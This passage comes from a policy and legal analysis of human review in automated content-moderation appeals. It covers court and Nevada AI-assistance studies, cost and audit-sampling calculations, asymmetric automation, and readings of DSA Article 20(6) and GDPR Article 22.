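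The most encouraging result comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which studied debt cases in Los Angeles courts, where a creditor can win by default if the defendant doesn't respond. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students had up to ten minutes per case to check a list of legal requirements. Half had an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and linked it to quotations from the files. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than the others, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On the hardest requirement, which concerned the date of the last payment, students alone were right 78% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 88%.

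The court's own staff average about four minutes per case. The court rejected none of 92 sampled requests for default judgment on the requirements the researchers audited, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. In the experiment, students without AI rejected such cases in 8 of 11 reviews. They had far less experience than the court's staff, but more time and a checklist. The numbers are small, but a platform might gain more from giving reviewers ten minutes and a clear list of questions than from giving them a better AI model.

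### When a person makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies expect, so the policies legitimise faulty systems that governments should have fixed or never bought. He says they also shift blame to front-line staff. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that their form of oversight works.

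The argument also applies to platforms. A company that promises human review can keep a bad classifier in place, then blame individual moderators when its mistakes get through. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of the same "scapegoating" and notes that many failures are outside the person's control. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, and that people may be bad at evaluating bans on Gmail accounts.

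The first part of his argument looks too strong as a general claim, because people in the Los Angeles experiment oversaw the AI reasonably well when they had time, training and quotations they could check. His second point holds up better, because a rule that merely requires a human reviewer doesn't give that reviewer any of those things.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In Nevada, a state official called a referee holds a video hearing when someone appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). A Google system then reads the transcript, compares it with the law and relevant cases, and recommends a decision for the referee to verify.

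The state signed the contract in August 2024, but poor accuracy delayed the launch. In March 2026 the employment department planned to start using the tool within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The Nevada Independent's opinion column *Wrong answers, faster* describes the tool as already rolled out and says claimants can't opt out. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or overlooked documents. Christopher Sewell, who directs the department, said it had fixed both problems.

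The expected time savings depend on whether human checking is counted. Fordham IPLJ (2024), a law journal, gave an estimate that the process would shrink from three hours to five minutes. The department now says that the AI takes five minutes and human checking adds 10 to 30 more, while a ruling without AI takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool may therefore save no time on simple cases. It saves hours on complicated ones, but those are also the cases where a careful check should take longest. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes the objection that the savings appear only if "the review is very cursory".

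A Nevada referee has a big advantage over a platform's moderator, because the referee has already heard the parties and can form a view before opening the draft. A moderator who opens an appeal with the machine's recommendation at the top of the screen hasn't heard from the parties. The referee's role fits an old principle of US administrative law that whoever hears a case must also decide it. An essay on the legal review site Jotwell traces that principle to the Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States*.

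A referee's approval is a formality if the referee would have approved the draft whatever it said, and the state can test for this. It could compare the tool's error rate with how often referees change its drafts. The contract requires state workers to judge at least 90% of the tool's decisions correct. At exactly 90%, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, so if referees changed only 20, they would sign at least 80 wrong rulings. The state could also add a few drafts with known errors to the queue and count how many the referees catch, correcting any they miss before a claimant receives a ruling. Finally, it could check how long referees take, since a referee who approves a long ruling in one minute can't have checked it against the documents. Platforms could run all three tests on their own reviewers.

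### Which appeals should go to a person

Reviewers' time is limited, so a platform has to decide where to spend it. A simple rule is to send an appeal to a person when:

(machine error probability − human error probability) × harm of an error > cost of review

The left side is the harm we can expect human review to prevent. The table shows two cases with invented figures, assuming a reviewer costs $20 an hour.

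| | Hidden comment | Closed business account |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error probability | 10% | 12% |
| Human error probability | 5% | 6% |
| Harm of an error | $2 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | $0.10 | $300 |
| Cost of review | $0.67 (2 minutes) | $10 (30 minutes) |
| Send to a person? | No | Yes |

With these error rates, a two-minute review would be worth its cost only if wrongly hiding a comment did more than about $13 of harm. The harm in the business account case is far above that threshold. Griffin and Stallman also favour human review for lost accounts, and say in their Verfassungsblog essay that the review should let the user communicate with the moderator.

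The result depends heavily on whose harm the platform counts. If it counts only the $100 of profit it would lose with the account, human review prevents just $6 of expected harm, so it is no longer worth its $10 cost. The owner would still lose the same income, but the platform doesn't bear that loss. This is a good reason not to leave the calculation entirely to the platform.

The human error probability must also reflect how reviewers actually work. Suppose a hurried reviewer corrects only one in ten of the machine's mistakes on business accounts and makes none of their own. Their error probability is then 10.8%, and the review prevents $60 of harm, where a careful one would prevent $300. Even the hurried review is worth its cost, so the rule still calls for it and can't be used alone to detect poor reviewing. If reviewers are no more accurate than the machine, the rule never sends them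 a case, however much is at stake.

Some adjustments make the rule more realistic. Wrongly keeping an honest shop closed and wrongly reopening a fraudulent one cause different amounts of harm to different people, so the platform should estimate each separately and add the results. One decision can also settle many appeals. If it covers 200 copies of the same hidden comment, the harm at stake is $400, and human review prevents $20 of it for the same 67 cents.

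The only benefit included in the rule is the prevention of errors. A user may also want a person to explain the decision or take responsibility for it, even when the machine is more accurate. A platform that accepts these as valid reasons for human review has to add their value to the left side or exempt some kinds of cases from the calculation.

### Letting the machine grant appeals but not reject them

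A platform can also divide the work by outcome, an approach called asymmetric automation. Software is allowed to grant an appeal on its own, but a person must review an appeal and make the decision to reject it. People with obviously good cases then get a quick answer.

The arrangement saves less work than it may seem, because most appeals fail. In the earlier example of 1,000 appeals, a machine with errors like the first machine's would grant 149 and leave 851 for people. Even a flawless machine would leave 700. If the machine granted appeals at YouTube's reversal rate of 9.6%, reviewers would still have to read about nine in ten.

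The extra work helps more people with good cases win their appeals. Of the 851 appeals that people read in the example, 186 deserve to succeed. If the reviewers recognise two-thirds of those, another 124 people win, which brings the total to 238 of the 300 with good cases, up from 114 with the machine alone.

The benefit shrinks if reviewers realize that their queue contains only appeals the machine did not grant, because they then effectively know its decision before reading the case. The platform can prevent this by mixing in some appeals that the machine would have granted. This delays a few straightforward grants, but it also lets the platform measure how often reviewers disagree with the machine's grants.

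Asymmetric automation is open to abuse through bulk appeals and through wording that spammers have learned will succeed, because no person sees the appeals that the machine grants. If a spammer appeals the closure of 10,000 accounts and the machine wrongly grants 5% of the appeals, 500 accounts come back. If better wording raises the rate to 25%, 2,500 come back. Platforms can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve grants for groups of linked accounts and for the most dangerous kinds of content.

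Spammers can also overwhelm the reviewers. A million generated appeals, at two minutes each, would occupy about 42 full-time reviewers for half a year. The platform would need an exception that lets software reject duplicates and obvious bulk appeals, or a form long enough to deter bots. Each exception lets a machine reject some people's appeals, so the platform then needs to check that it is rejecting the right ones.

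The arrangement also suits only appeals that ask the platform to restore something. When someone who reported a post appeals to have it taken down, granting the appeal removes another user's post. Letting software grant these appeals freely would give people who organise mass reporting a second chance to silence someone, so a person has to approve each removal.

### Checking a sample of the machine's rejections

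Where software does reject appeals, the platform can have people re-examine a random sample. The aim is to estimate the wrongful-rejection rate, meaning the share of rejected appeals that should have succeeded. If the true rate is about 5% and the platform wants to know it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the number of cases it needs is:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

Here 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence, 0.05 and 0.95 are the shares of wrong and right rejections, and 0.01 is the margin of error. The required sample size is almost the same for a platform with a million rejections as for one with 20 million. At ten minutes each, 1,825 cases take about 300 hours to review, which any large platform can manage. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many cases.

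The machine may do far worse in one language or on one rule than the overall figure suggests. Separate estimates for each of the EU's 24 official languages would require reviewing up to 43,800 cases, which would take about nine reviewers half a year. In a language with few speakers, such as Maltese, there may be so few rejections that people can read them all.

A low wrongful-rejection rate can also be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 100 of them deserve to win. The machine grants 50 of those 100 appeals and rejects everyone else. Only 50 of its 950 rejections are wrong, about 5%, yet half the people with good cases have lost. An audit should therefore report both the share of rejections that are wrong and the share of good cases that are rejected, which requires sampling granted appeals as well.

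The auditors need to be more reliable than the system they are checking. If they misjudge 5% of cases in each direction, a true wrongful-rejection rate of 5% will look like 9.5%. More than one auditor should judge each case, without seeing the system's answer. Worledge and colleagues collected three independent judgements on every requirement in their court audit and took the majority view.

That audit also found errors that individual challenges can miss. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond to the claim at all, so the court seldom hears an objection. The researchers reviewed 188 default judgments without waiting for complaints. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely, and that the court should have reduced the amount in another 10%. With so few cases, the 4% figure is rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2%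 to 8%. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) argue more generally in *Designing for Contestation* that appeals correct individual decisions but may not expose a bias built into an algorithm, and that audits are better placed to find it.

A sample of rejected appeals leaves out people who never appeal, so a platform also has to sample its initial decisions to reach them. Griffin and Stallman would give this work to a smaller, better-trained and better-paid group of experts, who could see what triggered each decision and feed their corrections back into the system. They also suggest that when a classifier wrongly closes an account, reviewers relabel the training examples that contributed to the mistake.

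An audit sample would leave out almost everyone whose appeal the software rejected. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms left their decisions unchanged in about 27.6 million EU complaints. If software had made all those decisions, a sample of 1,825 would have included about one in 15,000 of them. With a wrongful-rejection rate of 5%, the auditors would have found about 91 of the nearly 1.4 million complaints that should have succeeded. If many of the mistakes share a cause, such as a misread slang word or a bad entry in a matching bank, the platform can search for the other cases and reopen them. It can't find unrelated mistakes this way, so each person affected by one would need someone to look at their own case.

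## What the Digital Services Act requires

The last sentence of Article 20 of the Digital Services Act determines whether EU law entitles people who appeal automated decisions to human review. It can mean that a person must take part in deciding every complaint, or only that people must supervise the system that decides them. The rest of the article is clearer, and some automated appeals violate it under either reading.

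### How the complaint procedure works

Anyone affected by a moderation decision can complain, and so can a person or organisation that reported the content, according to the text in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*. Complaints can be about content (including limits on who sees it), access to the service, the account, or the ability to earn money from posts. People can also contest a refusal to act, such as a platform's decision to leave up a threat they reported. But Article 20 covers only decisions based on the law or the platform's own terms, so a creator who loses income because a platform scraps a payment scheme for commercial reasons can't use it.

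Platforms must accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after informing the user of the decision in the way the Act prescribes. For a restriction, the notice must include clear and specific reasons. Ströbele Romero reports that Meta often tells people only that they broke "a" guideline, and several Berlin clubs that lost their Instagram pages in spring 2026 said they got no reason. A notice without specific reasons makes the complaint harder to write, and a user could argue that it does not start the six-month period.

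The system must be easy to use and help people submit precise, well-supported complaints. Platforms should not impose formal requirements such as citing legal provisions, according to Recital 58 in the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 58*).

Platforms must handle complaints in a timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary way, but the Act sets no deadline in days. News organisations get more protection under another EU law, the European Media Freedom Act. A very large platform must give them its reasons before it suspends them or restricts their content, and must normally allow them 24 hours to respond. If they complain afterwards, it must give the complaint priority. An ordinary Instagram user who films the aftermath of an air strike gets the reasons only after the platform has acted, and their complaint gets no priority.

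A platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds to conclude that the content broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, or that the platform was wrong not to act on a report. It must also do so if the complaint contains information showing that the user's conduct does not warrant the penalty. This could help people who admit to a post but think a permanent ban is too harsh, and people like Athenia Rodney, whose accounts were taken over by hackers. Because the duty depends on what the complaint contains, a platform can't know whether it must reverse a decision until a person or a program has considered the complaint.

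The platform must then send the user a reasoned decision without undue delay, and tell them about out-of-court dispute settlement and other ways to seek redress. The Act requires platforms to disclose their use of automation in the initial decision, but Article 20 does not require them to say whether software decided the complaint. A user may therefore know that software removed a post but not whether software also rejected the appeal, which makes it hard to prove a breach of any rule about human involvement.

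People can be suspended for sending manifestly unfounded complaints, but the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, limits these to complaints that a layperson could see are unfounded "without any substantive analysis". Losing an earlier appeal doesn't meet that standard. If YouTube counted people as abusers merely because they tried again after a template rejection, many of its 1.5 million suspensions would be hard to justify. People must also have a way to challenge the suspension.

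### Two readings of paragraph 6

Paragraph 6 of the article sets two conditions for decisions on complaints: suitably qualified staff must supervise them, and platforms must take them "not solely on the basis of automated means".

The case-by-case reading relies first on the word "decisions" in paragraph 6, which refers to the reasoned decisions in paragraph 5, the individual answers that platforms send to complainants. If software reads a complaint, applies the rule and sends a rejection, that decision rests on automated means alone, even if people closely monitor the overall error rate. The word "and" also supports this reading. If supervising the system were enough to stop its decisions from being solely automated, the ban on solely automated decisions would add nothing to the supervision requirement.

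Griffin and Stallman defend the supervision reading in their Verfassungsblog essay, arguing that the wording seems to leave room for people to play a higher-level role instead of examining every complaint. Ordinary usage supports them up to a point. A head chef supervises other people's cooking without tasting every dish, and it would be strange to say that someone supervised a decision they made themselves.

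Griffin and Stallman's main evidence is Recital 58, which describes complaint-handling systems that are accessible, lead to fair outcomes and "are subject to human review where automated means are used". They point out that the grammatical subject is "systems", not "complaints". They argue that people must therefore review the complaint system as a whole, but the platform can leave individual decisions to software.

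They are right about the grammar, but the phrase is less decisive than they suggest. A system "subject to human review" could be one that people inspect from time to time, or one in which a person reviews the outcome. Recitals also help interpret an EU law but don't override its articles, and the article uses the word "decisions".

The supervision reading also needs a limit. People wrote the policy, labelled the training data and set the threshold, so every automated decision has some human work behind it. If that work counted as supervision, no decision would ever be solely automated and the prohibition would prohibit nothing. Griffin and Stallman propose more demanding supervision, by experts who can correct the software and who know which topics are sensitive at a given moment, such as political misinformation before a close election. They also want platforms to watch for coordinated attempts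 to misuse the complaint system. These are good proposals, but paragraph 6 doesn't mention them, and a platform could adopt the supervision reading without them.

#### What the rule is for

Under Recital 58, users should be able to contest decisions "easily and effectively", and the outcomes should be swift and fair. Software is usually faster, but the experiments on correlated errors suggest that a similar model given the same material would often miss the original system's mistakes. Griffin and Stallman note that the Act never explains what contesting a decision is ultimately meant to achieve, which limits arguments based on its purpose.

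The Act lets platforms automate their initial decisions as long as they disclose it, but it requires human involvement at the complaint stage. If supervising the system is enough even at that stage, someone could lose an account and then an appeal without any employee seeing the case. The first person to examine it might work for an outside body whose rulings don't bind the platform. Lawmakers may have intended this, but it would be an odd result for a rule that seems meant to put a person somewhere in the process.

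Scale is the best practical argument for the supervision reading. Griffin and Stallman cite a three-month period in which YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. But paragraph 6 applies to complaints, which are far fewer than removals. If the very large platforms in the EU could give every complaint two minutes with about 1,900 reviewers, as estimated earlier, they could comply with the case-by-case reading. Compliance would become much more expensive if courts decided that two minutes was too short.

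Griffin and Stallman also find it remarkable that the Act barely regulates moderators' pay, working conditions or training if it really depends on a huge workforce of them. This is weaker evidence, because laws often require work to be done without regulating the jobs of the people who do it, and paragraph 6 does at least require "appropriately qualified" staff.

The requirement that supervising staff be qualified may matter more than either side of the debate suggests, because it applies on both readings. Meta reported in mid-2025 that it had no reviewers for Irish. A company in that position would struggle to show that qualified staff supervise its decisions about posts in Irish, even if they only have to check samples. Someone who supervises copyright complaints would presumably need to know the exceptions for parody and quotation.

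#### Where account closures fit

Griffin and Stallman's exception for people who lose access to a platform altogether is sensible, but paragraph 6 doesn't distinguish between a closed account and a hidden comment. If its wording allows software to decide complaints about hidden comments under general supervision, it also allows software to decide complaints about closed accounts.

The duty to handle complaints diligently is a better legal basis for the exception. What counts as diligent can depend on the stakes and the platform's resources. A company with thousands of reviewers that closes a 20-year-old account and lets software alone reject the appeal may not have been diligent, even if it has satisfied paragraph 6. A platform could meet the same standard with much less work in disputes about hidden comments. The two readings would then differ less in practice, since a person would review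 the most serious cases under both.

#### The drafting history

The Commission's original proposal, from December 2020, barred platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and did not mention supervision. Negotiators later added the wording about qualified staff, but the addition alone doesn't show its purpose. It may have been an extra safeguard on top of the original ban, which would favour the case-by-case reading, or it may equally have been a way of specifying how much human involvement is enough, which would favour Griffin and Stallman's.

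The case-by-case reading seems slightly stronger, mainly because the prohibition applies to decisions and would otherwise have little effect. It requires a person to take part in each decision, but not to redo the whole review for every complaint. For example, a reviewer who looks at an image once and rejects 50 identical complaints about it has taken part in all 50 decisions. The Act does not specify how much a person must do to keep a decision from being solely automated.

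### How other EU laws word the requirement

Two slightly older laws also require human involvement in moderation, in different words.

| Law | What the requirement applies to | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Decisions to remove or block an upload | Human review |
| Terrorist content regulation, Article 5(3) | Technical measures against terrorist content | Human oversight and verification |
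| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Decisions on complaints | Supervision by qualified staff, and not solely automated |
| Digital Services Act, Recital 58 | Complaint-handling systems | Human review where automated means are used |

The Copyright Directive gives users the clearest right to human review. Platforms that host users' uploads can be liable for copyrighted material, so they have a strong incentive to block anything that resembles it. A filter may recognise a song but miss that the video is a parody. Users can therefore complain, and decisions to block or remove their uploads must be subject to human review. The EU's Court of Justice has treated this as one of the safeguards for freedom of expression when platforms block lawful content by mistake.

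This comparison supports the supervision reading. EU lawmakers had already attached human review directly to individual decisions in the copyright rule, and they could have copied that wording into Article 20. They used "supervision" instead, and put "human review" in the recital, next to "systems". One explanation is that they wanted a looser standard for a much broader law. Article 20 covers hidden comments, lost advertising income and refusals to act on reports, while the copyright rule covers only blocked or removed uploads.

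Yet the recital's use of the same phrase could also mean that lawmakers had the same idea in mind. If the supervision reading is right, someone whose holiday video is removed because of a song in the background can insist that a person review the decision, but someone who loses a whole account over an alleged breach of the platform's rules can't. It's hard to think of a reason to give the stronger right to the person with less to lose, except that lawmakers were particularly worried about copyright filters when they wrote the copyright directive.

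The regulation on terrorist content deals with removal, the stage before an appeal. Platforms must remove material within one hour of an official order, unless circumstances are exceptional, and those exposed to such content may also have to take measures of their own. They don't have to use automated tools for this, but if they do, they need safeguards, in particular "human oversight and verification", to ensure that the tools are accurate and don't remove lawful material.

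The regulation's requirement clearly applies to the tools, which gives some support to the idea that EU law can require human control of a system without requiring a person in every case. But the regulation uses two words, "oversight" and "verification", where Article 20 uses one. Oversight fits the monitoring of a tool, while verification suggests that someone checks what it produces. Neither word helps much in interpreting "not solely on the basis of automated means", which has no counterpart in the regulation. The closest match is in the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing".

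These comparisons narrow the gap between the readings a little by making it less likely that Article 20 requires a full human re-examination of every complaint, since lawmakers could have said so more plainly. They don't explain how a decision that no person has handled can avoid being solely automated.

### Five designs under both readings

The choice of reading matters for some appeal systems and hardly at all for others. The table compares five of them.

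| Design | Case-by-case reading | Supervision reading |
|---|---|---|
| Score reuse | Unlawful | Unlawful, because nobody considers the complaint |
| Machine decisions with sampled audits | Unlawful | Lawful if the audits are serious |
| Machine rejections that a person approves in batches | Depends on what the person looks at | Probably lawful |
| Machine grants, human rejections | Grants technically unlawful | Lawful |
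| Human decision from a machine summary | Lawful if the person can see past the summary | Lawful |

**Score reuse** ignores everything the user wrote, so the platform can't know whether the complaint contains grounds for a reversal. However a court reads paragraph 6, the platform breaches the duty to reverse unfounded decisions, even if excellent staff supervise the system.

Many users appeal without giving a reason, which leaves the platform less to consider. But the platform can't rely on the lack of a reason if its form had no box for one, because the Act requires the form to help people support their case.

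The two readings differ most on machine decisions with sampled audits. In this design, a language model assesses the post, the rule and the user's argument, and sends a reasoned answer. Staff later check a random sample. On the case-by-case reading, every decision is unlawful when the platform sends it, and a later audit can't change the basis on which it was made.

Under the supervision reading, the design is lawful, but staff must be able to correct the errors they measure, for example by changing the model, lowering a threshold or reopening a batch of wrong decisions. They would also need to check more cases in small languages and after sudden events, where an overall average is least informative.

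Suppose the software puts 500 proposed rejections on a screen and an employee approves them all in ten minutes, or 1.2 seconds each. The employee has formally taken part in every decision but can't have considered any of them. If this satisfied the case-by-case reading, that reading would protect users less than a good audit would. Griffin and Stallman object to rules that simply require a person to confirm what an algorithm has decided, and their objection is most persuasive here.

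The answer changes if the 500 complaints concern the same image, because one careful review could settle nearly all of them, provided the software has separated out any copies with a different caption. A court that adopted the case-by-case reading would therefore need to consider what the employee saw and could do, not just whether an employee was present.

Under asymmetric automation, software may grant an appeal but only a person may reject one. This conflicts with a literal, case-by-case reading of paragraph 6, which covers all complaint decisions, including those the user wins. On that reading, software may not restore a post on its own, even when removing it was an obvious mistake.

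Platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in about 17.7 million of the complaints with disclosed outcomes in the second half of 2025. Under the literal reading, people would have to confirm all of these reversals even if software could grant them correctly. At two minutes each, this would occupy about 740 of the 1,900 reviewers, who could otherwise spend that time on rejections. Users would also wait longer for a result that everyone agrees on.

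A court could avoid this by treating paragraph 6 as a protection for complainants, who have no reason to object when they win. That argument doesn't work when the complainant wants another user's post removed, because granting the complaint harms the other user, who then has to file their own.

A human decision made from a machine summary easily passes on the supervision reading. On the case-by-case reading, the word "basis" matters, because a reviewer who reads only the software's summary and follows its recommendation has made a choice based entirely on machine output. A platform would be much safer legally if reviewers also saw the post and the user's own words, and had enough time to read them.

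Platforms that want to comply under both readings can combine software with human review. Software can group similar cases, prepare the files and propose obvious reversals, while people approve the reversals in batches and examine the rejections. This still costs far more than using a model to answer every appeal, so the legal uncertainty is worth a lot of money to the companies.

### Enforcement so far

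The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on April 30, 2024. On October 24, 2025, it announced its preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the appeal mechanisms did not appear to let people explain themselves or provide supporting evidence. For example, someone whose Facebook page had been blocked could not attach a document to prove that the page was theirs.

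If the Commission had confirmed these findings, it could have fined Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission accuses Meta and TikTok of failing to meet their transparency*. Meta avoided a fine by offering to change its systems. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made the offer legally binding and gave the company four months to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

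Two of the commitments concern appeals, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Meta will add a text box where users can explain their complaint, and let them attach up to three files. The other commitments concern reports of illegal content. Users will be able to file these in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta will stop urging them to consult a lawyer first.

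The text box is a bigger improvement than it sounds. Under the new system, Fran Soza Martínez, the journalist in Berlin, could actually send the documents that Meta said it was reviewing. Three files should be enough for proof of identity and a message about a hacked login, but perhaps not for a long dispute about a series of strikes.

But these commitments concern what users can submit and leave open who or what will read it. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship and has documented more than 360 reports from EU countries in 2026. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that she wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press Meta for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. People who contact such an organisation are not a representative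 sample of users, but she is right to ask how the evidence will be examined.

The settlement also leaves the law less clear than a final decision might have. To find Meta in breach, the Commission would have had to explain what an effective complaint system needs, but it accepted practical changes instead. It also adopted two closing decisions in the same proceedings because the conditions for continuing the investigation were not met, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The parts of the case about deceptive advertising, disinformation and the visibility of political content continue.

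The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings, but in early December 2026 it had none open on Meta's content moderation or complaint procedures, so it was not formally examining Meta's use of automation in appeals.

National regulators enforce Article 20 too. In November 2025 Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into X, partly in response to information from HateAid and a user's complaint. The regulator is examining whether people can appeal when X refuses to remove something they reported under its terms of service, whether X informs them of the outcome and their right to appeal, and whether the complaint system is easy to find and use. These questions concern the opening paragraphs of Article 20 and the duty to inform, and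 do not cover whether software decides the appeals.

Neither the Commission's case against Meta nor the Irish questions to X settles what paragraph 6 means. Regulators have started with defects visible from outside, such as a missing text box. To test paragraph 6, they would have to ask for internal records showing how many complaints a human reviewer opened, how long the reviewer spent on them, and how often the reviewer disagreed with the software. The Court of Justice has the final say on what paragraph 6 means, and a national court hearing a user's lawsuit can refer the question to it.

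Independent auditors check very large platforms every year, so they can't wait for a ruling on which reading is correct. If nobody reads the complaints, an auditor could approve the system under the supervision reading but would have to fail it under the case-by-case reading. If auditors published the interpretation they used, outsiders would at least know what a positive audit means.

Meta's new forms are due by the end of March 2027. Once they work, Meta will have explanations and documents for appeals that used to arrive with nothing attached. It will then be much harder for the company to defend a rejection based only on the original score, because it will have evidence it had a duty to consider.

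## Human review under data protection, labour and consumer law

People in the EU who lose an account may have a right to human review regardless of how the courts interpret Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of software alone to make serious decisions. Laws on platform work and newer rules in the UK, California and Colorado also address such decisions. Some would allow a second automated review to be final, and several don't cover ordinary social media accounts.

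### When GDPR Article 22 applies

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives as typical examples a scoring model that refuses a loan and fraud software that deactivates a driver's account.

A company may not let software make such a decision alone unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

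The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines first adopted in 2017 that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has "the authority and competence to change the decision". A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's results. When a person asks for human intervention, the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person has supplied. An employee who only confirms that the classifier gave a high score would not meet this standard, and neither would a second automated review, however accurate, because no human intervenes.

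Article 22 leaves a gap when an employee properly considered the initial decision. That decision was not solely automated, so Article 22 gives the user no right to have a person decide the appeal, and the platform could let software reject it. The user could argue that the rejection is a new automated decision because it keeps the account closed, and the platform would reply that the harm came from the first decision. The user's argument is stronger when the appeal contains new evidence, since no person has considered it.

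### SCHUFA and the reviewer who follows the score

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA said that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she might not have received a proper explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied making the decision. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so companies must comply even if nobody complains.

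The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, applied this reasoning to moderation in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). Under the draft, removing a post still counts as a solely automated decision if the human reviewer "draws strongly" on the algorithm's recommendation.

This stretches the ruling quite a lot. In SCHUFA, the score and the loan decision came from different companies, so the woman could have ended up with no one to answer her. A platform runs the classifier and employs or contracts the reviewer, so it can't blame someone else for the decision. Taken literally, the phrase would also cover a careful moderator who checks the evidence and agrees with an accurate model.

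A more sensible test would be whether the reviewer would have disagreed if the evidence had pointed the other way. Platforms can measure this by planting known errors, as suggested earlier for Nevada's referees. Many reviewers might do badly, since people in the experiments often followed wrong suggestions.

### Does Article 22 cover moderation?

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers a moderation decision depends partly on how much the decision affects the person. Regulators consider whether it affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it excludes or discriminates against them. Hiding a comment would rarely qualify. Permanently banning someone like Camille Hanson, whose business depended on nearly a million followers, very likely would. The EDPB's draft said that removing allegedly illegal content could sometimes have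 a significant effect, and that suspending people for misuse, such as frequently posting clearly illegal content, may well significantly affect their rights. The GDPR protects individuals, so a company that loses its page can't use Article 22 itself.

The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on September 17, 2026, after receiving 33 responses to its consultation. More than half came from businesses and their associations, which focused on Article 22 among other things. None of the main changes listed in the EDPB's report on the consultation (2026) concerns the test for human involvement, but one makes automated moderation easier to justify. The final version recognises moderation as a matter of substantial public interest and treats the Digital Services Act as providing the safeguards that Article 22 requires when a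 law authorises automated decisions.

Human review also helps platforms with sensitive data. Article 22 bars automated decisions based on data such as someone's health, religion or sexuality, unless the person has explicitly consented or there is a substantial public interest. A classifier that removes a user's post about their own breast cancer symptoms may well be using health data, and platforms would struggle to get explicit consent for every such post.

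The change makes the two laws depend on each other. If the Digital Services Act authorises the decision, its own safeguards matter most, and the main one on appeal is Article 20(6). If that provision requires only supervision of the system, a user might have no right under either law to have a person decide the appeal.

In the SCHUFA ruling, however, the court said that the safeguards in an authorising law must include at least the rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. If the Digital Services Act has to meet that standard, its complaint procedure should give people a human reviewer when they ask for one. This is a good argument for the case-by-case reading of Article 20(6), at least for serious decisions. The EDPB left the question open. In its draft, it said that interpreting the Digital Services Act was for that law's own regulators and the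 courts, and that complaining under Article 20 doesn't take away anyone's GDPR rights.

The EDPB made this change in its section on reports of illegal content, but nearly all moderation decisions enforce the platforms' own terms. The Digital Services Act regulates how platforms enforce those terms, but it doesn't require them to ban anyone for lawful spam or nudity. A platform would find it harder to claim that the Act authorises those decisions, so it might rely on its contract with the user instead. The user would then have the explicit right to human intervention, so someone banned under Instagram's own rules could have a clearer right to it than someone whose post was reported as illegal.

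A platform that relies on the contract must also show that automation is necessary. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in six months and could hardly have had people examine them all. It received only 3.8 million complaints about closed accounts, so it would be harder to argue that decisions on those complaints had to be automated too.

### Finding out whether a person decided

Article 20 does not require platforms to tell users whether software decided their complaint, but the GDPR may give users a way to find out. It requires companies to disclose that they make automated decisions covered by its Article 22 and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied, Rijo reports. A company that considers the explanation a trade secret must take that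 claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information.

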